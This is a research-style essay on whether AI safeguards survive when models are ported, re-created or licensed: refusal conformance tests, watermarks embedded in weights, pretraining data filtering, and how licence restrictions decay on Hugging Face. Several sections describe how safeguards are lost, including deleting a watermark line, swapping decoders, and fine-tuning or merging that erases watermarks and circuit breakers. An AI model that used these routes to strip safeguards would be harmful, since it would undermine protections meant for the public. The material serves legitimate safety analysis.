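Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, shows what happens when a port omits a check unrelated to misuse. The model transcribes audio in 30-second windows and sometimes invents text, especially during silence, or gets stuck repeating a phrase. OpenAI's reference code has several checks for these errors, which *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes.

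The code first transcribes a window at temperature 0. If the text compresses to less than 1/2.4 of its size, it is probably repetitive. If the average log probability of its tokens is below −1, the model's confidence was low. In either case, the code retries at temperature 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0. It treats the window as silent if the model gives "no speech" a probability above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1.

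OpenAI added its decoding methods one at a time and measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words that are wrong, on seven collections of long recordings. Together they reduced the average from 11.0% to 10.0%, and the silence check accounted for 0.4 points of this. The retries did not change the average, though they may help with rare failures.

Several ports lacked some of these checks. In June 2024, whisper.cpp had its own test for repetition but no working silence check. Its header file, *whisper.h*, included a setting for the no-speech threshold with the comment "TODO: not implemented" beside it, and changing the number had no effect. The developers added the silence check that December, along with another fix for invented text, but the check can still miss silence when the user has set the language in advance.

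In July 2024 a developer of Bumblebee, the Elixir library, wrote that Whisper may invent text when given silence or noise, and that two thresholds from OpenAI's code might be worth adding to Bumblebee (jonatanklosko, 2024, *Explore silence detection in speech-to-text*). In the forum thread *Inconsistent output between PyTorch and HF whisper medium models*, a user of Hugging Face's version asked why it invented significantly more text than OpenAI's code. Neither report gives a count of the invented words, and the forum user hadn't established that missing checks were the cause.

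Like an output filter, Whisper's checks run after the forward pass, so they were easy to leave out. But users complain when a silent recording produces sentences, which gives developers a reason to add the checks. Users are less likely to report getting an answer that the original model would have refused.

### A conformance test for refusals

A developer could publish a test that detects such changes before anyone complains. It would need a fixed set of prompts, the reference code's result on each, a tolerance and a rule for passing.

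The number of prompts depends on how small a change the test should detect. Suppose the reference code refuses 98% of harmful requests and a port only 95%. This sounds minor, but it means that 5% of such requests succeed instead of 2%. If the developer tests the two programs on separate random samples of prompts, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.95)² ≈ 590

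prompts. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the two programs are equally good, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

Running the same prompts on both programs can reduce this number, because some requests are harder to refuse than others, and with separate samples one program may happen to get more of the hard ones. With shared prompts, only those on which the programs differ affect the result. The saving depends on how many refusals the port gains while losing others:

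| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net fall | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% of prompts | 0% | 3 points | about 260 |
| 4% | 1% | 3 points | about 430 |
| 4.9% | 1.9% | 3 points | about 590 |

The last row assumes that the two programs' refusals are unrelated, in which case pairing has no advantage. In practice they are usually related. In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B, the two refusal rates differed by about five standard errors with shared prompts. With separate samples of 400, the same rates would have differed by only about three.

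The rule for passing shouldn't be "no significant difference", because almost any port would pass if the test had only 50 prompts. A better rule makes the port show that its loss is within the tolerance. With n shared prompts, L refusals lost and G gained, the port passes if

(L − G)/n + 1.645 × √(L + G − (L − G)²/n) / n < 0.03

The left side is an upper limit, the largest fall in refusals that is reasonably consistent with the results. If the reference code refuses 588 of 600 prompts, a port that loses 15 of those refusals and gains 5 has an upper limit of 2.9 points and passes. One that loses 18 and gains 6 has an upper limit of 3.3 points and fails, even though its measured fall is only 2 points. A port whose true refusal rate is 3 points lower would fail about 95% of the time.

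The test should send ordinary text through the finished program with its default settings. Supplying token numbers directly, as programmers do when they compare logits, would skip the template and the system prompt. The test also needs a second set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with a limit on how many more of them the port may refuse, because a port that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The developer should run the reference code more than once to see how much the verdicts vary by chance. If the original has an output filter, some prompts have to trigger it.

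Such a test need not take much time or hardware. Willison's *Running a gpt-oss eval suite against LM Studio on a Mac* reports that OpenAI's own test for gpt-oss implementations took around 3.5 hours on a laptop. That test consists of 30 mathematics questions, each run eight times, and OpenAI's repository also has checks for tool calls. Moonshot's full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. A refusal test would have more prompts than OpenAI's mathematics test, but most of the answers should be much shorter.

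The harder problem is getting people to run the test. Someone who ports a model under a licence like Apache 2.0 doesn't need the developer's approval, so failing the test has no consequences for them unless their users care, much as Apache could distribute its version of Java without passing Sun's test suite. Moonshot has some influence over hosts. It gives them early access to new models so they can check their systems, and it plans to keep a public leaderboard of their results. It can also test a host through the host's public API without asking permission. But it can't make the host fix the problems it finds, and it can't test a quantized copy that someone runs on their own laptop.

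## Safeguards in the weights, and models re-created without them

A developer who can't make other people run a conformance test can put a safeguard in the weights instead. Everyone who ports the model has to load the weights, so they get the safeguard even if they have never heard of it. They also usually compare their port's output with the original's, which helps preserve the safeguard, because a port that reproduces the network's output also reproduces any watermark the network adds to it.

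Later training can weaken or remove many of these safeguards, and Casper and colleagues think enough training can undo the safeguards of any model. Someone who re-creates a model starts with new weights, which contain none of the original's safeguards.

### A watermark in the image decoder

Anyone can remove the watermark in Stable Diffusion's reference code by disabling one line, as Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues pointed out in *The Stable Signature* (2023). They moved the watermark into the weights of the decoder, which produces the final pixels.

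They began by training two networks together. One hid a message in a picture, and the other, the extractor, learned to read the message even after cropping or JPEG compression. They kept only the extractor. Then they chose a fixed 48-bit message and trained the decoder a little further, so that the extractor would find this message in every picture the decoder produced. This training minimised

L = L_m + 0.2 × L_i

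where L_m measures how badly the extractor reads the message and L_i measures how visibly the picture differs from the original decoder's version. It used fewer than 500 images and took one minute on a single graphics processor.

To check a picture, the developer counts how many of the 48 extracted bits match the message. In an unmarked picture each bit matches with a probability of one half, so the chance of at least 44 matches is

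Σ_{j=44}^{48} C(48, j) / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

With a false-positive rate of one in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues detected 99% of unedited pictures from their own image generator, 84% after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, and 65% after combined cropping, brightening and compression. After the same crop, their method got 95% of the bits right, while the method from Stable Diffusion's reference code got 52%, about what guessing would achieve.

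The mark appears only in pictures from the trained decoder. A port that combines the rest of the generator with another compatible decoder will lose it, and people do swap decoders, often to get sharper pictures. The method works best if the developer never publishes an unmarked decoder, but those for the early versions of Stable Diffusion are already public. Fernandez and colleagues found it hard to train the mark away without visibly damaging the pictures, but other researchers reported in 2024 that they had done so with little loss of quality.

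### Watermarks in language-model weights

The watermark that Anthropic announced for Claude's text depends on the program that picks each token. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, put a text watermark in the weights instead. The developer takes the weights θ of a single layer and adds a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to each of them:

θ′ = θ + ξ

The list of random numbers, ξ, is the secret key. The developer publishes θ′ and keeps ξ and θ private. The noise is too small to spoil the text, but it makes some wordings slightly more likely.

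To test a text y, the developer computes the gradient g = ∇_θ log p_θ(y), which shows how each original weight in the layer would have to change to make that text more likely. The score is

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the watermarked model wrote the text, g tends to point in the same direction as ξ, and the score is high. If the text has nothing to do with the key, the score follows a standard normal distribution no matter who wrote it. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false alarm for 1% of unrelated texts. Block and colleagues care about this guarantee because schools have wrongly accused students of cheating on the basis of unreliable detectors.

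They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Accuracy on school mathematics questions changed by less than two percentage points in each model, which is within the margin of error. They generated the text with vLLM, an inference engine that contains no code for this watermark. The engine's programmers therefore don't have to do anything for the watermark to work in a port.

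However, GaussMark misses a fair number of texts. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts from the same noise and then trains the model further, rewarding it for text with a high ψ and penalising it for poor writing. In 200-token passages, at a 1% false-positive rate, this raised detection from 78.8% to 96.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 71.2% to 98.2% for Llama 2 7B. The text was about as natural as before by the paper's measures. That false-positive rate would still mean about ten false alarms per 1,000 human-written essays, far worse than the image watermark's rate of one in a billion.

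Only someone with the key and the original weights can run either detector. A teacher trying to find out whether any of 100 models had written a text would need every developer's cooperation. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) compares text watermarks against the EU AI Act's four criteria (reliability, interoperability, effectiveness and robustness) and finds that no method meets all of them yet.

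### How long the watermarks last

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, put several watermarks into Llama 2 7B and then modified the model in ways that are common for open-weight models. After each change, they generated 100 passages and counted how many the detector flagged. The table gives their results for GaussMark and for a distilled watermark, which a developer creates by training the model to imitate a watermarking program's choices. The false-positive rate was 5%, so a result near 5% means the watermark is gone.

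| Change to the model | GaussMark | Distilled watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Half of the weights set to zero | 91–97% | 98–100% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 68% | 50% |
| 500 steps of further training on general web text | 48% | 35% |
| 2,500 steps of the same training | 29% | 22% |

Each result is based on only 100 passages, so differences of a few points mean little. Quantization changed refusal rates by tens of points in some models but hardly affected the watermarks. The watermark would almost certainly survive if a programmer ported one of these models to a laptop and compressed it to fit.

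Further training does much more damage, at least when it changes all the weights. After a model watermarked with GaussMark was trained for 500 steps on mathematics problems, the detector still caught 69% of its general passages, but the watermark had weakened more in its mathematical text.

Merging means combining the weights of two or more models, usually to get the strengths of each. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have shared over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Probably few of them were thinking about watermarks. In the paper's test, merging a watermarked model in equal parts with the unmarked original cut the detection rate of the GaussMark watermark from about 89% to 34%.

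Their remedy simulates merging during training. At each step, the program temporarily averages the model with its unmarked original, then adjusts the model so that this average also produces watermarked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 points on average and by up to 51 points, and the unmerged model wrote as well as one with an ordinary distilled watermark.

Fine-tuning still weakens these watermarks. When Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models on German or mathematics, average detection on text of the same kind fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25%. MarkTune keeps substantial detection power after 1,500 steps of a lighter form of fine-tuning, but mostly because its signal starts out stronger, since it fades about as fast as the others.

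A watermark in the weights therefore works well when people port a model unchanged, but is much less reliable when they adapt it. Text may still have come from an adapted copy even if a detector finds no watermark in it.

### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

A developer can also keep a model from learning something by filtering its training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how the researchers had filtered the text.

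The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for about 6,000 specialist terms and kept more than 90% of documents because they contained fewer than two. A small classifier, trained on papers that experts had labelled, then judged the rest. The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list flagged, 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The weak version used the classifier in the last 50 billion tokens of training to keep harmless scientific documents that the word list had flagged. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

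The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. The unfiltered model answered about half correctly, while the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group that led the project, reports no notable loss of unrelated knowledge with the weak filter. The strong filter slightly reduced scores on a general knowledge test.

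This kind of safeguard should survive a port better than refusal training does. A wrong chat template or a missing system prompt can make a model more likely to answer, but it still can't give an answer it never learned. EleutherAI makes the same point about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules.

The effect of filtering also survives some later training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers in 10,000 steps, and their scores stayed below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, failed after a small fraction of that training. It even failed after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which contained no biorisk papers and did not raise the filtered models' scores at all. Somebody who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose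 could therefore undo circuit breaking without noticing, but would probably leave the effect of filtering intact.

EleutherAI describes the filtered models as resistant to tampering rather than robust, because enough good training data would eventually teach them the subject. The models can also use information supplied in a prompt. When the researchers included a summary of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A wrapper that adds web search could therefore restore some of the knowledge that filtering removed, but porting the same weights without adding search would not.

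Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrower scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. They also cite a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

### Durability in the 2026 literature

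Most researchers who discussed filtering in 2026 considered it more durable than safeguards added after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the estimate that filtering makes a model over ten times more resistant to learning the unwanted capability. It also says that the best methods for making a finished model forget something withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues add that such methods tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

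The advantage of filtering training data may grow with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at modelling viral proteins, but no worse at others. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and that performance was also harder to restore.

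Other work tries to improve on filtering. A mostly harmless document may contain a few unwanted words, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppress the unwanted knowledge during training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

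*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) seriously challenges these results. Two networks can give identical answers and still respond very differently to further training, because many different sets of weights can produce the same function. The paper reports that changing the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model without changing its answers takes little compute and gives it the same apparent resistance as a filtered one. If so, slow relearning is poor evidence that filtering caused the resistance, and filtering may add little or none of its own.

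This objection concerns people who train the model further. It doesn't show that the filtered models know the missing biology, so filtering still helps when a model is ported faithfully. But the evidence for this benefit comes from tests, not actual misuse. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues call the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models a key evidence gap.

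### What a re-creation inherits

A re-created image decoder has no hidden message, and re-created language-model weights have no secret noise. The second developer may also have collected hazardous documents that the original developer removed.

Safeguards in the weights can carry over to a re-created model if the second developer trains it on the original model's outputs, as well as working from its description. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model to imitate a watermarked one of the same design, and it picked up most of the watermark's strength. Gaps in the original model's knowledge can also carry over, since a model can't pass on what it never learned. But a developer who collects their own data, as the developers in the next two cases did, gets neither the watermark nor the gaps.

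### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full weights and the training data, saying it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so withholding the weights was the main safeguard. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August.

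Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees in computer science at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on 22 August 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gokaslan and Cohen collected a similar set of pages in the same way and adapted the code of Grover, a model of similar design from another group. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google gave them for free. On most of the standard texts they tried, their model predicted the next word about as well as OpenAI's.

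They argued that replication was easy enough for others to do too, and that researchers needed such a model to develop defences. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, the public had had a comparable model for about 11 weeks.

The public replica came six months after OpenAI's announcement, partly because of cost and partly because several people who could have released one sooner chose not to. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student, announced a replica in June but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI and others.

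### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them, which makes it useful for designing drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. They explained the method in detail but released neither code nor weights. Scientists could use the model only for non-commercial work, on a free website with a daily limit.

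Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind said the company wanted to give scientists access without compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. DeepMind had also consulted more than 50 experts about possible risks, including biosecurity, but Kohli's stated reason for the limits was commercial. The case therefore doesn't show a safeguard being lost, but it is good evidence of how quickly competent teams can rebuild a valuable model without its weights.

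Several companies produced their own versions of AlphaFold 3 within months. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. The company reported a 77% success rate on a standard test of placing drug-like molecules in proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The Chinese technology companies Baidu and ByteDance had also produced versions by early November, with ByteDance's called Protenix.

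DeepMind released its code on 11 November and offered the weights to academics on request, again for non-commercial use. Six days later, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, with weights and code that anyone could use commercially. The project had taken about four months. The researchers reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's and estimated that training Boltz-1 had taken roughly a quarter of the computing time.

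All these teams could train their models on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. If DeepMind had left viral proteins out of its training data as a precaution, each team would still have found those proteins in the archive and had to decide for itself whether to use them.

### How much time withholding buys

Defenders of withholding can argue that re-creating a model is expensive and slow, and that even a delay is worth having. Both cases partly support this. It took six months for a public re-creation of GPT-2 to appear, and four to six months for AlphaFold 3. OpenAI used the nine months before GPT-2's full release to study possible misuse with outside researchers and build a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. That work would have been less useful if everyone had received the model on the first day.

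However, the price kept out only some of the people OpenAI was worried about. A $50,000 price would stop most individual spammers, but not a government that wanted to run a propaganda campaign. The price also fell quickly. In July 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy reproduced a model of GPT-2's size in 24 hours for $672.

Early re-creations make later ones easier too. Gokaslan and Cohen published their collection of web pages as OpenWebText, which researchers still use. Scharff et al. and Zhao et al. both trained their watermarked models on parts of it. The Boltz-1 team also published its training code, so the next team didn't have to work out what DeepMind's paper had left unclear.

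We can't infer much from either case about the largest current models, which cost far more to train. Their developers also publish less about how the models work. In these two cases, OpenAI and DeepMind had described their methods, and most of the necessary data was public. A developer who kept the method secret as well as the weights would probably have more time before others re-created the model.

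A different model with similar abilities can cause the same harm as an exact copy. For frontier models, how soon such a model appears is the better measure of how long withholding weights delays that harm. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and Bengio and colleagues put the gap at about a year. The October 2026 work on protein models gives a figure of a few months. Withholding weights thus seems to delay the harm by a few months to a year, and by less if a model is cheap to train and many people want it.

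## Licences on the weights and how their restrictions fade in derived models

Instead of withholding a model's weights, a developer can publish them under a licence that restricts their use. Every port needs the weights, so the licence applies whether the model runs in PyTorch, llama.cpp or Elixir. It usually also covers derivatives, such as fine-tuned, merged or quantized copies. It doesn't cover a re-creation, because the developer of a re-creation never copies the licensed weights.

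### What three licences require

Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence (RAIL stands for Responsible AI Licenses). According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the CreativeML licence's terms come from the licence of BLOOM, a language model. Such licences let people use and redistribute a model freely as long as they follow certain restrictions on use.

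*"Attachment A" from Stable Diffusion's original license* reproduces the licence's list of use restrictions. Among other things, people may not use the model to break the law, exploit or harm minors, spread verifiably false information in order to harm others, or defame or harass anyone. None of the restrictions concerns the safety checker or the watermark in Stable Diffusion's reference code. A port that leaves out both therefore complies with the licence, and its users breach it only if they use the model for something on the list.

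Anyone who distributes the model or hosts it for others has to pass the restrictions on. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, a slightly later version, requires them "as an enforceable provision" in any legal agreement about the model's use or distribution. Someone who releases a derivative may choose a different licence, but under the preamble in *LICENSE SDXL1.0*, the new licence must include at least the same restrictions. The lawyer Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, quotes the same pass-on clause from Open RAIL-M and thinks the drafters could have done more. The wording left him unsure whether they mainly wanted to express ethical concern or meant to go after unethical uses.

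Black Forest Labs goes further with its image generator FLUX.2. Section 2(e) of its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires anyone who uses or distributes the model either to run filters that prevent unlawful or infringing content, or to have the output reviewed for such content, by a person or automatically, before it goes out. The filters can be the company's own or any others. Users and distributors must also disclose that AI produced the output wherever the law requires it.

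According to Black Forest Labs' documentation page *FLUX.2 dev*, the model's repository includes filters for explicit and infringing content. The company may also approach known deployers at random to check that they use filters or manual review. Paying customers have the same choice under the company's *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*.

Section 2(e) requires a result without specifying the program, so it applies even to someone who has rewritten all the code. But a programmer can still publish a port without a filter after testing it by looking at each picture, which arguably counts as review. Each user of the port then has to add a filter or review their own pictures, and many will probably never read the licence. A filter also only has to block unlawful or infringing pictures, so it can let through lawful nudity that Stable Diffusion's checker would have blocked.

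Another FLUX clause forbids circumventing or removing "any security or protection" that the company uses with the model. This applies much more clearly to someone who deletes a filter from the company's code than to someone who writes new code without one.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes terms for several versions of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2's acceptable use policy prohibits, for example, promoting violence, harassing people and practising a profession without a licence. Llama 2's licence also prohibits using the model or its output to improve other large language models. Llama 3.1's licence drops this ban but requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama". None of the quoted terms requires Llama Guard or any other filter.

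| Licence | Duty | What the duty names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Don't use the model for the listed purposes | A use |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Put the same restrictions in later agreements | The text of a contract |
| FLUX | Filter or review output for unlawful and infringing content | A result |
| FLUX | Don't circumvent or remove the company's protections | An existing program or other protection |
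| Llama 2 | Follow the acceptable use policy | A use |
| Llama 3.1 | Begin the names of derived models with "Llama" | A label |

### Whether a developer could enforce the terms

These duties are much easier to enforce if copyright protects the weights, because the developer could sue even people who never agreed to the licence. Henderson and Lemley think that US copyright law probably doesn't protect weights. The Copyright Office requires a human author, but a training program sets the billions of numbers in the weights, and people choose only the data and the methods. The weights are also arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, which section 102(b) excludes from protection.

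A developer could reply that people who download a model copy the whole file, and that courts treat copying machine code as infringement even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that machine code is translated from something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights.

They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. Most developers collect the data automatically and own little of it, and US law has no separate right in databases. Making the argument would also mean telling a court that the weights contain the training data, which would help the authors suing AI companies for copying their work.

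Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) agree in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, but they found no settled precedent.

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract. Someone who clicks "I agree" to download Llama from Meta's official page has probably made a contract, since US courts require little more than reasonable notice of the terms. But people often upload copies of models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy has made no agreement with the developer.

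Federal copyright law may also override a contract that tries to control the copying of something copyright doesn't protect. Appeals courts disagree about this. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit held that copyright law generally doesn't override a simple contract between two parties. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that it did override a contract claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius, which didn't own the lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms.

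Henderson and Lemley expect terms against harmful uses to do better in such disputes than terms against building competing models. A ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy as well as restricting copying. FLUX's duty to filter seems closer to this kind of term, at least for unlawful content. The part about infringing content is more vulnerable because it resembles copyright law.

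Henderson and Lemley also consider a developer who releases an image model with a filter, which some users remove to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. They conclude that the developer could not sue under the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021 and these users already had lawful access to the whole model.

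The people in the pictures couldn't sue under the licence either. The FLUX licence expressly gives no rights to third parties, so only Black Forest Labs could enforce its filter clause.

As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of people without their consent. Meta sent takedown notices for unofficial copies of its Llama model in 2023, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. AI companies also have a reason to avoid such lawsuits, because many of them collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it, and a ruling that strengthened terms of use could hurt them.

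San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that used open models to make such pictures, but relied on California's unfair competition law. Henderson and Lemley generally prefer this route. They want legislatures to decide which uses of AI to prohibit, and they warn policymakers not to count on companies to enforce their own terms.

### The deterrent effect of a licence

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argued for licences that restrict how a model is used, on the grounds that ethical guidelines have no legal force and legislation takes a long time. A licence also gives developers an option between publishing a model without conditions and withholding it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

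Developers can also write terms to suit a model's known weaknesses. For example, a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States performs very poorly elsewhere, so one suggested clause forbids using it for forecasts outside that region.

Contractor and colleagues assumed that the developer owns intellectual property in the model, which Henderson and Lemley dispute. But they also argued that a licence can work without a lawsuit. Large organisations have lawyers review the terms of any software they adopt, and most would rather obey a restriction than risk expensive litigation.

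This argument holds up fairly well despite the doubts about copyright, because a cautious company lawyer is unlikely to rely on an untested theory that weights have no copyright. The deterrent also works better against accidental loss of a safeguard than against abuse. If a company's engineers port FLUX without its filter, the company's lawyers may tell them that they need one. Someone making illegal pictures at home has no lawyer checking their work and has already accepted greater risks than a breach of contract.

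Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that the developer has to detect violations and be prepared to sue. They expect adoption to be the biggest obstacle, since software projects with permissive licences tend to attract more contributors.

### How restrictions disappear from derived models

A licence can only deter people who know that it applies. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied how long this information lasts on Hugging Face. They collected data on 2,142,823 public model repositories in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and its derivative. They counted fine-tuned, merged and quantized models as derivatives, so a programmer who quantizes a model for llama.cpp and uploads it adds a step to the chain of derived models, even if they meant to change nothing else.

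A program searched the licence texts for restrictions on harmful use. In a test on 200 labelled licences, 96% of those it flagged had such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the licences that had them. The program identified 1,916 original models with restrictions, which had 133,812 descendants within ten steps.

Xu and colleagues then measured the share of descendants that still showed evidence of restrictions at each distance from the original. They fitted an exponential curve to these shares, which has a half-life of 1.31 steps and fits very well (R² = 0.98). If the curve starts at 100%, the share after h steps is

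R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31)

or about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. These are values of the fitted curve, so the actual shares differ somewhat.

The paper's best-known figure, a limit of seven steps, comes from a separate measure of whether the public evidence is sufficient to determine a model's status. A model fails if the licence information for it or any of its ancestors is missing or unrecognisable. It can also fail if it merges restricted and unrestricted models and the evidence doesn't resolve the conflict. A model that declares a permissive licence despite having an OpenRAIL ancestor can pass, because an auditor can see the contradiction.

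Only 38% of models passed one step from the original. The share was sometimes above half between two and four steps, then fell to 26% at six and 9% at seven. Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which no more than 20% pass, here the seventh. With a cutoff of 30%, the horizon would be six steps, and with 40% it would be one. The seven-step figure therefore understates the problem, since most direct descendants already fail.

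Merging has a small separate effect on the loss of restrictions. Among merged models with both restricted and unrestricted parents, 6.6% had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents were all restricted. The difference remained after adjustment for other factors, but the age of the models could still explain part of it.

Xu and colleagues attribute the decay to how people reuse models. Copying the weights carries over a model's abilities, but whoever derives the new model has to restate the licence on its page by hand. For comparison, they looked at PyPI, the main collection of Python software, where packages declare their dependencies in a machine-readable form. They scored licences from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average score was 0.53 for packages one step from a GPL package and 0.42 for those two steps away, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42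 up to the fifth step.

The comparison is suggestive, but it measures how strict licences are, not whether anyone can find them. Even in PyPI, licences lost about half their strictness at the first step. The main difference is that strictness in PyPI later levelled off.

Xu and colleagues stress that a restriction can remain legally valid after the evidence for it has disappeared. How much the missing evidence matters in court depends on whether copyright covers weights. If it does, someone who downloads a copy with no licence text still needs the developer's permission. If it doesn't, that person has probably not agreed to any terms, so the developer has no contract claim against them.

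### Remedies for missing licences

Hugging Face could fill in some of the missing licence information. Xu and colleagues simulated three rules for models without usable licence information. The platform could give such a model the strictest licence found among its ancestors, or pass on a licence only if the ancestors agree. Under the third rule, it would require every model to declare a licence, and a model that didn't would inherit one where possible or otherwise count as restricted. The table shows the average governance horizon, in steps, when the platform applies each rule to a given share of these models.

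| Rule | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherit the strictest licence | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 | over 30 |
| Inherit only if the ancestors agree | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | over 30 |
| Require a declaration, with "restricted" as the default | 7.3 | 8.5 | 19.8 | over 30 |

At 75%, results varied widely around the averages. Under either inheritance rule, the horizon could stay at seven steps or rise past 30, depending on which models the simulation happened to include.

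Inheritance doesn't help when a model's ancestors never stated a licence, and one such model can leave the status of its descendants unclear. The declaration rule works better because it gives these models a status too. But some of their creators may have wanted no restrictions, and the simulation doesn't count cases where the rule assigns the wrong status. Developers might also resent a platform that restricts their models by default.

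Xu and colleagues would also like licence information to travel with the model, for instance inside the weights file. It would then reach everyone who ports the model. But somebody would still have to write software that reads it, as with a PDF's permission flags, and a programmer who converts the weights to another format would have to copy it across.

### The conflict with open-source definitions

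Most of the popular models have no use restrictions to begin with. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had permissive open-source licences, and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

A licence that prohibits harmful uses isn't open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Definition, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, forbids licences to discriminate against fields of endeavour, so users don't have to ask whether the author approves of their work. This also rules out even sensible bans on uses such as surveillance or automated legal decisions. Contractor and colleagues give the example of the licence for JSON, a data format, which required people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". This requirement violated the definition and was too vague to stop anyone.

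An article from the software company Sonar accepts that RAIL licences aren't open by this definition, but suggests they might become the most important licences of the next few years. The restrictions also affect what others can do with derivatives. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, written for models derived from Stable Diffusion, includes a list of prohibited uses to be compatible with the original licence, and states that it is not a free software licence because of that list. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) likewise records that the Open Source Initiative has not approved the licence of FLUX.2 dev.

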